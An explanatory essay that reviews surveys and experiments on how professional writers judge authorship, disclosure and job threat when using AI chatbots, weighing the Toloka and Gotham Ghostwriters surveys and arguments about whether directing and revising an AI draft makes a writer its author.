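# How professional writers see AI-assisted writing: authorship, disclosure and fear of losing work

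## Who was asked, and what the terms mean

Many people who write for a living now routinely use AI chatbots, programs that answer typed requests with fluent text. For example, a freelancer hired to write an article on home insulation might describe the assignment to ChatGPT and get a draft within a minute. She might then cut a third of it, correct two facts, rewrite the opening so it sounds less like a brochure, and deliver the piece to her client for the agreed fee.

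Nothing went wrong in that case, but it raises three questions. The first is whose text it is. A program wrote most of the sentences, but she asked for them, judged them and stood by the result. The second is who should know. She could tell the client, the client could tell the readers, or both could keep quiet. The third is what happens to her livelihood. If a usable draft takes a minute, the client may offer half the fee next time, or use ChatGPT without her. Researchers have asked working writers about all three, and the answers depend a good deal on which writers they asked and what the words in the questions mean.

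### The terms

A professional writer is someone who earns money by writing text of any kind, such as novels, news stories, speeches or product descriptions. Researchers often use a narrower definition. *Surveying Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) counts only people who earn money from non-fiction, and stresses that they need expertise in a genre or field as well as general writing skill.

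AI-assisted text is text that a person produced with help from an AI system, which can range from a list of ideas to a full draft. AI-generated text is text whose wording comes mainly from the system. The insulation article is AI-assisted, and it is also AI-generated if most of its wording is still the chatbot's after the freelancer's edits. Writers do distinguish between the terms. In *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) asked them about labels for "AI-generated content" and for "content generated with the aid of AI", and their answers to the two questions clearly differed.

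Saying that a text is a writer's own can mean three things. An authorship claim is a writer's statement that he or she is the author. Felt ownership, which psychologists call psychological ownership, is the feeling that a text is one's own. Legal ownership means holding the copyright or the contractual rights, which depends on the law and the contract, not on how the writer feels about the text.

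Even without AI, ghostwriting can separate the feeling that a text is one's own from the claim of authorship and the copyright. A ghostwriter who has spent a year on an executive's memoir may feel that every line is hers, but the executive claims authorship by putting their name on the cover, and often gets the copyright under the contract. A chatbot adds another possible claimant, the AI provider, which is the company behind the chatbot (OpenAI, in the case of ChatGPT). So when a respondent ticks a box that says an AI-assisted text is "mine", the wording of the question doesn't always make clear what the respondent had in mind.

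Disclosure means telling a client, a publisher or a reader that AI played a part. Bernoff's report has an example near the end, a note that AI tools helped with research for the report's design and with picking comments to quote, but had no part in the analysis or the writing. Surveys mostly measure willingness to disclose, which is what writers say they would do. What they actually do could be very different, since disclosure may cost them money. Researchers use the term "disclosure penalty" for the lower rating that a text or its writer receives once people learn about the AI.

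Perceived job threat is how much a writer believes AI endangers their work. Writers may feel more or less threatened than their actual loss of commissions, fees or jobs would suggest.

### The Toloka survey

The study by Ivanova and colleagues comes closest to covering the freelancer's whole situation. They asked the same people about authorship, disclosure and job loss, which is rare. All the respondents worked through Toloka, a freelance platform (a website where clients hire freelancers) that specialises in labelling and writing data for generative AI.

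The questionnaire was based on video interviews with five volunteers, speakers of Zulu, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Filipino and Afrikaans, each with at least ten years in writing or editing. Ten more writers then reviewed a draft for structure and wording. The final version had 64 questions, five of them open-ended, and took around 45 minutes. The last part covered fear of displacement, the sense of ownership and authorship when working with a chatbot, and plagiarism. The questionnaire was open from 1 January to 10 February 2025. In a second stage, 36 writers used a chatbot to produce an advertisement for a local event in a language other than English and explained what they had to fix. That stage focused on language and culture and provides little evidence on authorship.

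Ivanova and colleagues picked candidates by language skills, writing experience and degrees in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philology, and invited them by email. About 40% responded, so the 301 answers came from roughly 750 invitations. The respondents were born in 49 countries. Slightly more than half were men, and more than three quarters held an undergraduate or a master's degree. Over half also had a job or a course of study unrelated to writing, which matters for questions about livelihood because losing writing work is different for someone with a second income.

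Of the 301 respondents, 220 (73%) used chatbots. The paper's summary refers to writers "regularly using AI", but percentages of all respondents also include the 81 who didn't use chatbots and so had no AI-assisted text of their own to think about.

These writers may not be representative of freelance writers in general, because they all came from a single platform. Much of the work there consists of making material that AI developers use to train and test their systems, so these writers earn part of their income from the technology they were asked to judge. That could make them friendlier to AI than other writers. It could also make them better informed about it, and perhaps more worried, since they see the systems improve up close.

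The second worry is that Toloka AI, the company that runs the platform, also employed some of the researchers. In the first version of the paper, three of the four authors gave Toloka as their affiliation, and only Ivanova gave a university, LMU Munich. The company paid respondents their usual hourly rate and promised to publish the results anonymously. Still, freelancers who hide AI use from clients have some reason to hide it from the platform that supplies those clients. The paper shows no sign that anyone was pressured, but if the survey misstates how many respondents conceal AI use, it probably understates it.

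Paying participants also has an advantage, because people who take part for the fee need not care much about AI. The sample should therefore have a smaller share of people strongly for or against AI than a survey of unpaid volunteers would.

Respondents had the chatbots of early 2025 in mind, mostly the free versions, since 65% of the users had no paid subscription. More than 90% preferred ChatGPT. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, after the survey had opened. Models have improved a lot since then, and a writer who in January 2025 found the output too clumsy to compete with their own work or to deserve shared credit might answer differently now.

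Ivanova and colleagues posted the paper on 7 April 2025, revised it on 30 July under the new title *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI*, and revised it again in 2026. The word "freelance" in the new title is a fair correction, given where the respondents came from. The first version, for example, doesn't give the response rate, and the latest lists only one author at Toloka AI. Anyone who quotes a figure from the study should check which version it comes from. The team also published the anonymised answers online, so other researchers can recount them.

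### The Gotham survey

A survey about five times as large, with respondents from quite different parts of the trade, provides a check on the Toloka results. Gotham Ghostwriters, an American agency that matches clients with ghostwriters, paid for it. Josh Bernoff, an author and coach for business books who spent years as a survey analyst, designed it and analysed the data. In August and September 2025 he collected 1,481 complete responses, 1,190 from writing professionals and 291 from fiction authors.

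The professionals were mainly content marketers, journalists, ghostwriters, non-fiction authors and editors, and 806 of them worked freelance or in an agency of ten people or fewer. Their average age was 51, about two thirds were women, and the median income was $91,200. Among those who stated their race, 92% were white. They differ greatly from the multilingual, internationally scattered freelancers on Toloka, so a finding that holds for both groups probably isn't due to one unusual sample.

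Bernoff recruited through the agency and through newsletters and associations, including the American Society of Journalists and Authors, the Professional Speechwriters Association and the language site Grammar Girl. This produced a non-probability sample, meaning that respondents chose to click a link rather than being drawn at random from a list of all writers. The only reward was a chance at a gift certificate or a copy of Bernoff's book, so people with strong feelings for or against AI had the most reason to respond. Bernoff gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for professionals and 6 for fiction authors, but adds that these would hold only for a random sample. They don't measure the distortion from self-selection, which could easily be larger.

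Gotham Ghostwriters, the sponsor, sells the work of human writers and has a commercial interest in how the public sees them. Bernoff says the agency neither influenced nor reviewed the findings before publication.

Bernoff dropped anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week or for whom writing and editing were a minor part of the job. This removed hobbyists, but also writers who could no longer find enough work, which is a drawback in a survey partly about lost work. He also dropped people who reported doing 19 or more of the 20 listed AI tasks every week, presumably to catch careless responses, though this may have excluded a few real enthusiasts.

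Much of the analysis is based on four classes of user. "Advanced" users work with AI every day and do at least six kinds of task with it in a week (15% of professionals). "Basic" users do three to five kinds a week (17%). "Dabblers" use it at least sometimes, or for up to two kinds of task a week (29%). The remaining 39% are "nonusers", a slightly misleading label, because the class includes people who use AI "rarely". Only 22% of professionals never use it. Nearly half of the nonusers have therefore tried AI, so some of the hostility in this class comes from people who have experience with it.

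A second round was collecting responses in autumn 2026. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026) opens with the same ten-hour screening question and is meant to measure how attitudes have shifted. As of early December, no results are out, but Gotham Ghostwriters promised a report early in 2027 on the study's web page. Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, expects it to give a first, tentative idea of how attitudes are changing. That seems right, but the new volunteers may differ from the old ones, so some of the apparent change in opinion could come from a change in who took the survey.

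### How many writers use AI

The available figures are far apart:

| Who answered | When | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 freelancers on Toloka | Jan–Feb 2025 | uses AI chatbots | 73% | Ivanova and colleagues |
| 1,190 writing professionals | Aug–Sept 2025 | uses AI for writing, editing or research at least sometimes | 61% | Bernoff |
| 291 fiction authors | Aug–Sept 2025 | uses AI at least sometimes | 42% | Bernoff |

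The highest of the four figures comes from TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University. It surveyed 155 communication professionals, almost all in Denmark, in November and December 2025 and found that 92% used AI tools in their work, about half of them daily. The respondents came through a consulting firm, 71% had received some training in AI, and the researchers call the sample narrow.

Differences between these surveys are weak evidence of a trend over time, because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. The Toloka form referred to "everyday tasks", which may be wider than paid writing, while Bernoff leaves out people who use AI only rarely. The mix of occupations probably matters even more. In the Gotham sample, use ranges from 84% among thought leadership writers (who write articles that present executives as experts) to 33% among copy editors, with public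 relations at 73% and journalists at 44%. Ivanova and colleagues found a similar order, with public relations and communications at the top and academic writing at the bottom, and they suspect the reason is the stricter demand for factual accuracy in academic work. A survey with more publicists and fewer journalists will therefore report more AI use, even if use within each occupation has stayed the same.

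Among respondents on Toloka, chatbot use was not associated with age, gender or years of experience. Bernoff's advanced users were on average three years older than the nonusers.

Ivanova and colleagues concluded that writers tend either to avoid chatbots or to use them heavily. Among chatbot users on Toloka, 56% used them almost always and 35% often. Fiction authors show a similar split, with 49% never using AI and 23% using it daily. The professionals in the Gotham sample are spread more evenly.

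The way the freelancer produced the insulation article is fairly common. In Bernoff's Gotham survey, 63% of the professionals who use AI at least sometimes have it generate text that they then edit, or roughly 38% of all the professionals surveyed. Only 7% of users publish AI text without significant editing. In the Danish sample, 49% use AI for first drafts, and 59% say they almost always edit its output extensively. But the most popular uses in the Gotham sample are more modest: suggesting titles (72% of users), replacing a web search (71%), brainstorming and finding the right word (68% each). Respondents asked about a text written "with AI" may therefore picture anything from a machine-made draft to help from a thesaurus, so opposite answers about authorship don't necessarily mean that they disagree.

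All of these are self-reports. For comparison, YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found in 2026 that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% a year earlier, and that 17% do so at least weekly. The weekly figure for Bernoff's professionals was 45% in 2025, though his question also covered research. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, examined finished text instead, and found signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten of a random sample of 10,000 webpages from July 2026. This is consistent with the higher rates that writers report, because someone who asks a chatbot for five headlines and uses one counts as an AI user in a survey but leaves no detectable trace on the page.

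### Why different writers may answer differently

Novelists, corporate writers and platform freelancers sell different things. Novelists sell books under their own names, usually keep the copyright and live off royalties and reputation, so doubt about who wrote the sentences is doubt about the product. Bernoff analysed fiction authors separately because their economic model is so different. Corporate writers produce text that goes out under the name of a company or a chief executive. They worked without a byline long before chatbots, and may have no say in which tools they use. Among respondents employed at companies or larger agencies, 14% said their managers required them to use AI for writing, and another 19% said their managers had suggested it. Platform freelancers typically work for clients they never meet, who can easily switch to another writer or a chatbot, so disclosure and job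 loss are immediate practical matters for them. On Toloka, much of the text is used to train a model and may have no reader in the usual sense. Writers' views also depend on temperament and training. Among the writing workers in NYU Tandon's *Rivalry as a Craft*, a screenwriter said, "If I let AI do my work, it would make me miserable inside," while a paralegal thought that people who don't use it put themselves at a serious disadvantage.

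## Writers who claim full authorship

Ivanova and colleagues covered authorship mainly in question 60 of their questionnaire. They asked the 301 freelancers on Toloka how they perceive the ownership and authorship of content created in collaboration with AI chatbots, and let them choose one of five answers.

| Answer, in paraphrase | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is a tool that assists me, and I keep full ownership and authorship | nearly 50% |
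| The content belongs to the user, who directs the prompts and refines the output | 18% |
| I'm unsure how to determine ownership or authorship | 19% |
| The user and the chatbot should share authorship, or (a separate answer) the content should be in the public domain or belong to the provider | about 13% for the two answers together |

In the paper's summary, writers "largely agree" about ownership. That is fair if the two answers that treat the text as the user's are combined, since about two thirds of respondents gave one or the other. At most half chose full authorship, and almost one in five didn't know.

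Even these figures are hard to interpret because the question combines ownership and authorship, and a writer can claim one without the other. A freelancer might think an AI-assisted article is hers to sell but feel that she isn't really the author of the paragraphs she didn't change. She could choose the user-ownership answer, which doesn't mention authorship, or say she's unsure.

In the first version of their paper, Ivanova and colleagues described the 18% who chose the user-ownership answer as seeing the user as the rightful owner "even without full authorship". In the latest version, they call this view "partial user ownership". The answer these respondents ticked contained neither qualification. "Without full authorship" could be inferred, since the tool answer mentions authorship and this one doesn't, but "partial" has no visible basis. The user-ownership answer also came first in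 the list, so some respondents may have ticked it simply to say that the text was theirs, without reading further.

Both answers also include a reason. A writer who thinks of the chatbot as a junior colleague, and claims the text because she rewrote most of it, could claim full authorship only by calling the chatbot a tool. The word "collaboration" in the question discourages that answer, because people don't normally collaborate with a tool. Nearly half chose it anyway, which suggests that many of them hold the view firmly, or that they read the answers more carefully than the question.

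Few of these writers can have based their answer on settled legal knowledge. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, respondents could name uncertainty about owning work written with a chatbot's help as a limitation of chatbots, and Ivanova and colleagues list this among the major worries.

### The tool argument

The tool answer contains most of an argument, and the user-ownership answer supplies the rest. Written out, it goes like this:

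1. A tool can't be an author.
2. A chatbot is a tool, because it acts on someone's direction.
3. Whoever directs the work and approves the result is its author.

The writer who prompts the chatbot and approves what it writes is the author of the text, and she is the only one because the chatbot is not an author.

The claims about tools only rule out the chatbot as the author. The text might still have no author, or some of the credit might belong to the people whose writing the model learned from. The case for the freelancer as author depends on the claim about directing and approving, which therefore needs testing.

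When a spell-checker corrects "recieve", nobody thinks its maker deserves credit as an author of the article. This may be mainly because the contribution is too small, rather than because the spell-checker is a tool. A friend who caught the same typo wouldn't become a co-author either.

A camera is a better comparison, since it produces the whole visible surface of the picture. The photographer is still the author, though she doesn't draw a single line, because she chooses where to stand, what to leave out of the frame and when to press the button. If she steps to the left, the picture changes in a way she could have predicted. A freelancer who goes through a dozen rounds with a chatbot, rejecting one opening and asking for a different order of points, has something like that control. But the chatbot also determines the kind of content a photographer would choose herself, such as which example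 appears in the second paragraph, and the same request sent again might produce a different example.

The same argument covers a freelancer who skips the dozen rounds, types a one-line request for 800 words on home insulation, skims the result and sends it off. She directed the work and approved it, so according to the argument she is its author as fully as if she had spent the afternoon on it. But if another freelancer typed the same line and got a different article, every difference between the two would come from the model, and neither writer could explain why hers turned out as it did. Calling either of them the full author seems a stretch. A defender can reply that direction has to be specific and that approval has to involve real judgement. That's reasonable, but then authorship comes in degrees that depend on how much the writer did with the chatbot, and calling the chatbot a tool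 no longer settles the question.

Ghostwriting is the hardest case for the view that directing and approving a text makes someone its author. Suppose an executive hires a ghostwriter for a memoir, tells her what to cover, reads the chapters, asks for changes and approves the manuscript. On this view, the executive is the author of the book and the ghostwriter isn't. Some people accept this, and the covers of such books reflect it. But it should worry the freelancer who claims authorship of what ChatGPT wrote for her, because her own client briefs her and approves her drafts. By the same principle, the client would be the author even of the work she wrote without AI.

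A defender of the freelancer's claim can say that directing and approving make someone an author only if no other author did the writing. The memoir already has an author because the ghostwriter is a person, but the freelancer can still claim the article if the chatbot is only a tool. The reason given for calling the chatbot a tool is that it acts on direction. That is just as true of the ghostwriter, so the defender needs some other difference between them.

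Some evidence also suggests that writers are poor judges of how far a system follows their direction. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three versions of a writing assistant that worked almost identically but looked different. One was a chat partner, one a magic quill, and one a control panel with menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity. The menus and sliders did nothing. Eighteen people, half of them professional creative writers, each used one version for 15 minutes. Some who used the control panel felt more in control because of it, and an AI consultant thought she could improve the text by adjusting the settings. Another participant turned the verbosity down and noticed little change. The study reminded one novelist who took part of a story about a 1950s pancake mix that people supposedly wouldn't buy until the makers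 told them to add an egg it didn't need.

A writer's feeling that she was in charge is weak evidence that she was. But the experiment doesn't show that writers' control over ChatGPT is an illusion, because only six people used the control panel and real chatbots do respond to instructions.

### Answering for the text

A more promising difference between the ghostwriter and the chatbot is that authors answer for what they write, and only the ghostwriter can be held responsible. If the insulation article recommends the wrong material, the client will call the freelancer, who has to fix it and may lose the next commission.

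A science writer interviewed by Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) for *It was 80% me, 20% AI* defined authentic writing partly by whether the author could "feel strongly standing behind their own work" and was comfortable having their name on it. A comedy writer in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues said that a human collaborator can explain why a line works, while an AI "can't defend those choices". He had used the chat version, which gave only scripted replies. A current chatbot can produce a defence of almost any line, so the stronger objection is that it faces no consequences if the defence is wrong.

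This view accounts for ghostwriting. An executive who hires a ghostwriter for a memoir still answers for it in public, and in that sense is its author.

But a person can answer for a text without having written any of it. A university can punish a student for handing in a bought essay because the student answers for it, but that doesn't make the student its author. Newspaper editors answer for articles they never touched. So the reply is a good explanation of why a chatbot isn't an author, but to show that the freelancer is one, she still has to point to something she did.

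### What writers count as their contribution

Hwang and colleagues asked professional writers about authorship while the experience of writing with AI was fresh. They recruited 21 writers on the freelance platform Upwork and collected data between June and October 2023. One writer didn't show up and another dropped out. The remaining 19 worked in science fiction, romance, poetry, biography, lifestyle and science writing, among other genres. Some had written professionally for less than five years and some for more than twenty. Four had no experience with generative AI, and several of the others used it only for editing.

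Each writer first defined authenticity in writing and sent in a sample of about 200 words. They then wrote two short passages in an editor where pressing Tab brought up around five suggested sentences from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In one of the two sessions, the model had the writer's sample to imitate, which the writers didn't know until the end. The researchers interviewed them after each passage.

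The writers' definitions of authenticity show what they thought made a text theirs, although authenticity isn't the same as authorship. Some definitions were about who had produced the text, and others were about whether a reader could recognise the writer from the style and choice of words. Most often, in 16 of the 19 definitions, the writers mentioned their experience, their feelings or their reasons for caring about the subject. An Asian American romance writer said that ChatGPT could put together a story about the Asian American experience from online sources, but doubted that it would be authentic. By this standard, work written without AI can also be inauthentic. A poet had ghostwritten articles on subjects that they had no feeling for, and considered that work inauthentic.

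Despite these demanding definitions, most of the writers did not disown passages that GPT-4 had helped with. They considered AI-assisted writing authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by "content gatekeeping", one science fiction writer's phrase for actively deciding what goes into the text, rather than by word count. Nearly all of them said that they start with some idea of where a piece is going, and they worried that without one they might just follow the AI's suggestions.

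This is a stricter version of the principle that whoever directs and approves the work is its author, because the writer must also start with a plan and make decisions throughout. It excludes the freelancer who requested an article in one line and skimmed the result, but it doesn't clearly exclude the ghostwriter's client, who may have had a definite plan and argued over every chapter.

Some writers want to do more than accept or reject what an AI writes. *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling assistant, quotes a writer who objected to being "reduced to just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad". Others in the study felt that the text was theirs because they had edited it extensively, but several felt that it lacked an authorial voice or noted that the AI had generated most of it.

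A split such as "80% me, 20% AI" makes sense only if authorship depends on more than deciding what goes in, because the writer made all of those decisions. The interviews suggest that the source of the text also counts. Writers who cared about this felt that they were no longer the only source once an AI took part. Writers also pointed out that they couldn't tell where a suggestion came from or what it was based on, so a text that included it no longer reflected only their own memories and research.

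Many writers also believed that they had contributed much more when the model hadn't seen a sample of their writing, because its suggestions needed more revision. Working with the model that imitated them felt more like collaboration. But Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in the logs between the two sessions in how often writers asked for suggestions or what share they accepted. With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and acceptance rates don't measure how much writers revised a suggestion after accepting it. Still, estimates such as "I'd say 80%" look more like impressions than measurements.

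Readers may divide the credit differently. In the second part of the study, 30 people recruited on Reddit read passages by six of the writers. After they learned which passages had involved AI, their credit ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale, which represented equal credit for human and AI. They had seen only the finished passages, not the suggestions the writers had rejected.

The set-up also favoured the writers' claims. The suggestions came one sentence at a time, and a person who accepts or rejects each sentence separately controls what goes into the text. A freelancer who edits a complete draft produced in a minute has to judge everything at once, which makes it easier to let things through.

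### Do commercial writers claim more?

Ivanova and colleagues attribute the popularity of the answer that AI is a tool to the kind of writing their respondents do. They suggest that commercial writers claim more authorship than creative writers, likely because people who write non-fiction for a living base their professional identity on editorial control.

Writers whose claim to authorship rests on their ideas lose less of it when a chatbot supplies the wording. Most product descriptions have little personal voice to lose, and many of the writers Hwang and colleagues interviewed saw AI as suitable for writing that "requires less authenticity", such as science writing and blog posts that promote products. Creative writers often care more about the words themselves. In the experiment by Carrera and colleagues, the professionals, who came from literary fiction, tended to tie ownership to style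 and language, while the non-professionals tied it to ideas. One short-story author suggested judging ownership by how much text she had taken over unchanged. Reza and colleagues, whom Carrera and colleagues cite, found a similar contrast between academic writers, who valued content, and creative writers, who valued form.

I would not rely heavily on the contrast between professionals and non-professionals. In the same experiment, Carrera and colleagues found so few differences overall that they merged the two groups for their analysis.

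The Toloka survey can't settle the matter. All its respondents wrote non-fiction, so there was no creative group to compare them with, and the questionnaire had no item on editorial control as a source of professional identity. Two of its results also fit the explanation rather badly. Respondents who used chatbots and respondents who didn't held similar views on authorship. If the claim came from the experience of controlling a chatbot's output, people without that experience should answer differently. (A defender could say that the identity comes from years of editing in general, which the non-users have too.)

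The other awkward result comes from the advertising task, in which 36 writers produced an advertisement with a chatbot and then corrected it. They made minor edits or none in 58% of cases, and did a major rewrite in only 25%. One writer changed nothing because the advertisement looked exactly like something their town hall would create. These figures probably understate the writers' control, because the similarity measure tends to overstate how alike texts are and compares only the chatbot's last version with the final text. It therefore misses any changes that writers asked the chatbot to make. Some went back and forth with it up to 18 times. One said they would normally change a lot by hand, but had asked the chatbot instead so that the researchers could see the changes. Even so, many of these writers had little left to control once the chatbot had produced an acceptable draft.

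Other studies also make the distinction between commercial and creative writers less clear. The writers who told Hwang and colleagues about gatekeeping, which is essentially editorial control, were mostly creative writers. Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, found that people in journalism and science communication see AI that generates core ideas or drafts as a threat to their autonomy, skills and professional relationships. Control over the final edit evidently isn't enough for these non-fiction writers. But their concern was autonomy, and a writer can resent a tool and still claim authorship of work it helped produce.

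Many respondents may also have chosen the tool answer to say how writers ought to use AI. In a comment at the end of the Toloka questionnaire, one wrote that good writers use AI "as your assistant only and never rely on it completely". Someone who thinks this way can sincerely claim full authorship of AI-assisted text in general, because they have in mind text they mostly wrote themselves. They might claim much less authorship of an article that the chatbot drafted.

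## Whether it matters that AI wrote the text or only edited it

Published works often thank their editors but don't typically list them as authors, as He, Houde and Weisz (2025) note in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*. Many people apply the same distinction to chatbots, so that authorship depends on whether the AI wrote the text or only edited it. On this view, a freelancer who writes an article and has a chatbot correct the grammar is its author, because the chatbot did a copy editor's job. Her claim looks weaker if the chatbot wrote the article and she corrected the grammar. The argument that AI is only a tool would make her the author in both cases.

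### Question 61

Ivanova and colleagues raised the issue with the 301 freelancers on Toloka in question 61, which compared AI used for writing with AI used for editing. Three answers account for most of the responses:

- There is no difference, because the AI's contribution is the same in both cases (30%).
- The AI deserves more credit when it writes (24%).
- It depends on the extent of the AI's involvement (24%).

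Close to half of the respondents therefore thought that the AI's credit could vary with what it had done.

Ivanova and colleagues take the 30% to mean that AI does not affect authorship. But these respondents said only that the AI's contribution is the same in both cases, not that it is zero. Someone who thinks a chatbot deserves a joint byline whenever it contributes to a text could have ticked this option, as could someone who thinks it never deserves any credit. Question 61 doesn't show which view they hold, but most of the 30% probably lean towards the second, because few respondents chose shared authorship in question 60.

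Some respondents' answers to the two questions also seem inconsistent. In question 60, nearly half said that AI is a tool and that they keep full authorship. A tool with no share in authorship has none whether it writes or edits, so all of these respondents should have answered "no difference", but only 30% of the whole sample did. Even if everyone in that 30% had called AI a tool, close to a fifth of all respondents called it a tool without choosing the answer that seems to follow. Some may have picked one of the less common answers, but many writers may also accept the tool argument as a general principle and make exceptions when they think about particular jobs.

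A study by He and colleagues found that people do distinguish between kinds of contribution when they assign authorship credit. The researchers asked 155 knowledge workers, meaning people whose jobs consist largely of handling information, to imagine writing a text at a large technology company with a partner, which was an AI system for some and a colleague for others. The participants rated how much authorship credit the partner deserved in different situations. Their ratings varied with the type and amount of the contribution and with the partner's initiative, meaning whether it acted unprompted and whether it supplied content or only recommendations.

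Question 61 does not cover who initiates the changes, so "editing" is vague. A chatbot that checks a freelancer's article may return a list of problems, and she decides what to do about each. Or it may return a new version of the whole article, including a rewritten conclusion she never asked for. Both count as editing, but in the second case she may not notice everything that changed.

In the same experiment, participants gave the AI less credit than the human colleague for equivalent contributions, which suggests that authorship credit depends partly on who did the work. A writer can therefore believe that drafting deserves more credit than editing and still give a chatbot less credit for a draft than she would give a ghostwriter.

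### One article made in three ways

Suppose a freelancer has to deliver an 800-word article on home insulation. She could write it herself and ask a chatbot to tighten it, which changes 80 words. She could have the chatbot write a draft, then replace 320 of its words, reorder the sections, swap the main example for one from her own house and check every figure. Or she could take the chatbot's draft, change eight words and submit it.

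| | She drafts, AI edits | AI drafts, she revises heavily | AI drafts, she changes eight words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the AI | 80 (10%) | 480 (60%) | 792 (99%) |
| Answer: "no difference" | same AI contribution | same AI contribution | same AI contribution |
| Answer: more credit for writing | less for the AI | more for the AI | more for the AI |
| Answer: depends on the extent | little for the AI | more for the AI | most for the AI |
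| Rule based on word share | hers | mostly the AI's | almost entirely the AI's |
| Rule based on control | hers, if she checked the edits | hers | depends on how she read the draft |

"No difference" is hard to accept here unless it means that the AI's contribution never counts, because otherwise 80 words of tightening would earn as much credit as 792 words of article. The answer that gives AI more credit for writing than for editing separates the first article from the other two, but it treats those two alike, although the writer spent all afternoon on one and a minute on the other. "Depends on the extent" ranks the three articles correctly but doesn't specify how to measure extent, which matters a lot for the heavily revised article. The AI wrote 60% of its words, but the article is hers if extent is measured by control, because she decided what it would argue and in what order, and kept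 the AI's 480 words because she judged them good enough.

Word share also doesn't show how the writer produced the lightly edited article. She might have only skimmed the draft. Or she might have given the chatbot three pages of notes and a detailed outline, read the result line by line and found only eight words to fix. In both cases 99% of the wording is the AI's, but in the second the ideas and the structure are hers.

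Even in the first article, the chatbot might delete "unless the wall is damp" from a recommendation while tightening her draft, and she might not notice. Nearly all the words would still be hers, but the article would give advice she never meant to give.

Some real workflows are harder to classify than any of these. One ghostwriter in the Gotham survey told Bernoff they had uploaded more than ten hours of interviews with a client and had AI help draft an outline from them. If the ghostwriter then writes the book unaided, all the wording is the ghostwriter's, but the ideas came from the client and part of the structure came from the AI.

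Researchers have started to ask separately about different kinds of contribution to a text. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted reading and writing, participants rated how much they had contributed to the core ideas, the organisation and the wording, and then rated the AI on the same points. Separate ratings let a participant say that both contributed a lot to the organisation, which a single split such as 80 to 20 doesn't allow. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes several other schemes. Many include originality, effort and initiative, and one also covers control and how directly each party contributed. The schemes include different factors, so a writer who answers "it depends" could be referring to any of several things.

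### Does control over revision make the writer the author?

A writer who only requests a text and approves it has arguably done no more than a client does. Cutting, replacing and reordering passages gives a writer a better claim to authorship, because she can point to her own work in the result. This is the reasoning behind the idea that writers remain authors of AI-drafted text because they control how it is revised.

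To matter for authorship, control has to be used. A client can rewrite a freelancer's article before he publishes it, but that power doesn't make him the author if he never opens the file.

Doing more work doesn't reliably make people feel that the result is theirs. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing with AI, one participant took more credit for edits that needed several rounds of correction, because working out how to reach the intended result took some thought. Another went back and forth with the AI over the look of a road, got frustrated and accepted what was there. This participant considered the road mainly the AI's work and described the outcome as "you win". A third wanted a more specific look than the AI delivered and said "the effort I put in did not converge".

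These are a few people talking about pictures. But *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022), which compared two ways of writing with AI on a phone, similarly concluded that, for text, perceived authorship is "not a simple function of the number of user actions". A freelancer can ask for a less breezy opening twelve times and settle for the twelfth without having had much control over it.

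A better test is whether the text ended up the way the writer wanted. This explains the road example, and it also gives credit to an experienced editor who reads a draft slowly, checks each sentence and changes nothing. But the test only works if the writer wanted something in particular. One participant in the image study distinguished between pursuing their own intention and converging with the AI on a direction. Revising a chatbot's draft can easily turn into the latter. Suppose the draft on insulation covers costs, materials and installation. The freelancer corrects the costs, improves the part about materials and never thinks of damp, because the draft doesn't mention it. She controlled every sentence, but she only considered the topics already in the chatbot's draft.

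The finished article won't show this. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* argues more generally that methods that examine only the final product miss how a person and an AI shaped the goals together. The researchers instead traced direct contributions and indirect influences turn by turn through 638 logs of real collaborations. A log of the freelancer's conversation would show whether damp was missing from her notes as well or only from the draft.

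Control over revision therefore gives her a stronger claim to authorship of the heavily revised article than a word count would suggest, and a good one. She probably isn't its full author if the chatbot supplied the plan and she never reconsidered it. The argument supports her claim to the article with eight changed words only if she supplied the plan or seriously tested the draft. Few people would do that much work on every routine job.

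### How much writers change

In the advertising task, Ivanova and colleagues scored how similar each writer's final text was to the chatbot's last version. The mean was 0.84, where 1 means identical. Of the 36 writers, about 21 made minor edits or none (58%), six made moderate edits (16%) and nine did a major rewrite (25%).

A common way to calculate such a similarity ratio, described in the documentation of the programming language Python, is

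$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where M is the number of matching elements, such as letters or words, and T is the total number of elements in both texts. The strings "abcd" and "bcde" have three matching letters and eight letters between them, so their similarity is 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75.

Under this formula, if a chatbot writes a 100-word advertisement and the writer replaces 16 of the words, the similarity is 0.84. If she only makes cuts, she has to remove about 28 words to get the same score. Cutting a third of a draft and changing nothing else would give 0.80, although most people would call that substantial editing.

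The formula doesn't measure how important a change is. If the chatbot puts the event on Friday instead of Saturday, correcting it changes one word in a hundred, so the similarity ratio is 0.99. But without the correction, people would turn up on the wrong day. The ratio can also exaggerate how much the writer changed. If the writer swaps the two halves of the advertisement without changing a word, the ratio drops to about 0.5, because the method only counts matches that come in the same order.

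Small corrections were probably especially important in this task because the advertisements were in languages other than English. A wrong form of address or an expression that no local would use can spoil an advertisement, and fixing it may take one word. So the 58% who made minor edits or none can't all have been passive, and some may have found the two or three things that mattered.

The task also didn't measure authorship. The writers explained what they'd had to fix, but not whether they considered the advertisement theirs. A writer might have claimed an advertisement they hadn't changed because the instructions were good, or rewritten one without caring to claim it because it was made for a study. Matching each writer's edits with their answers to questions 60 and 61 wouldn't fully solve the problem, because those questions were about AI-assisted content in general.

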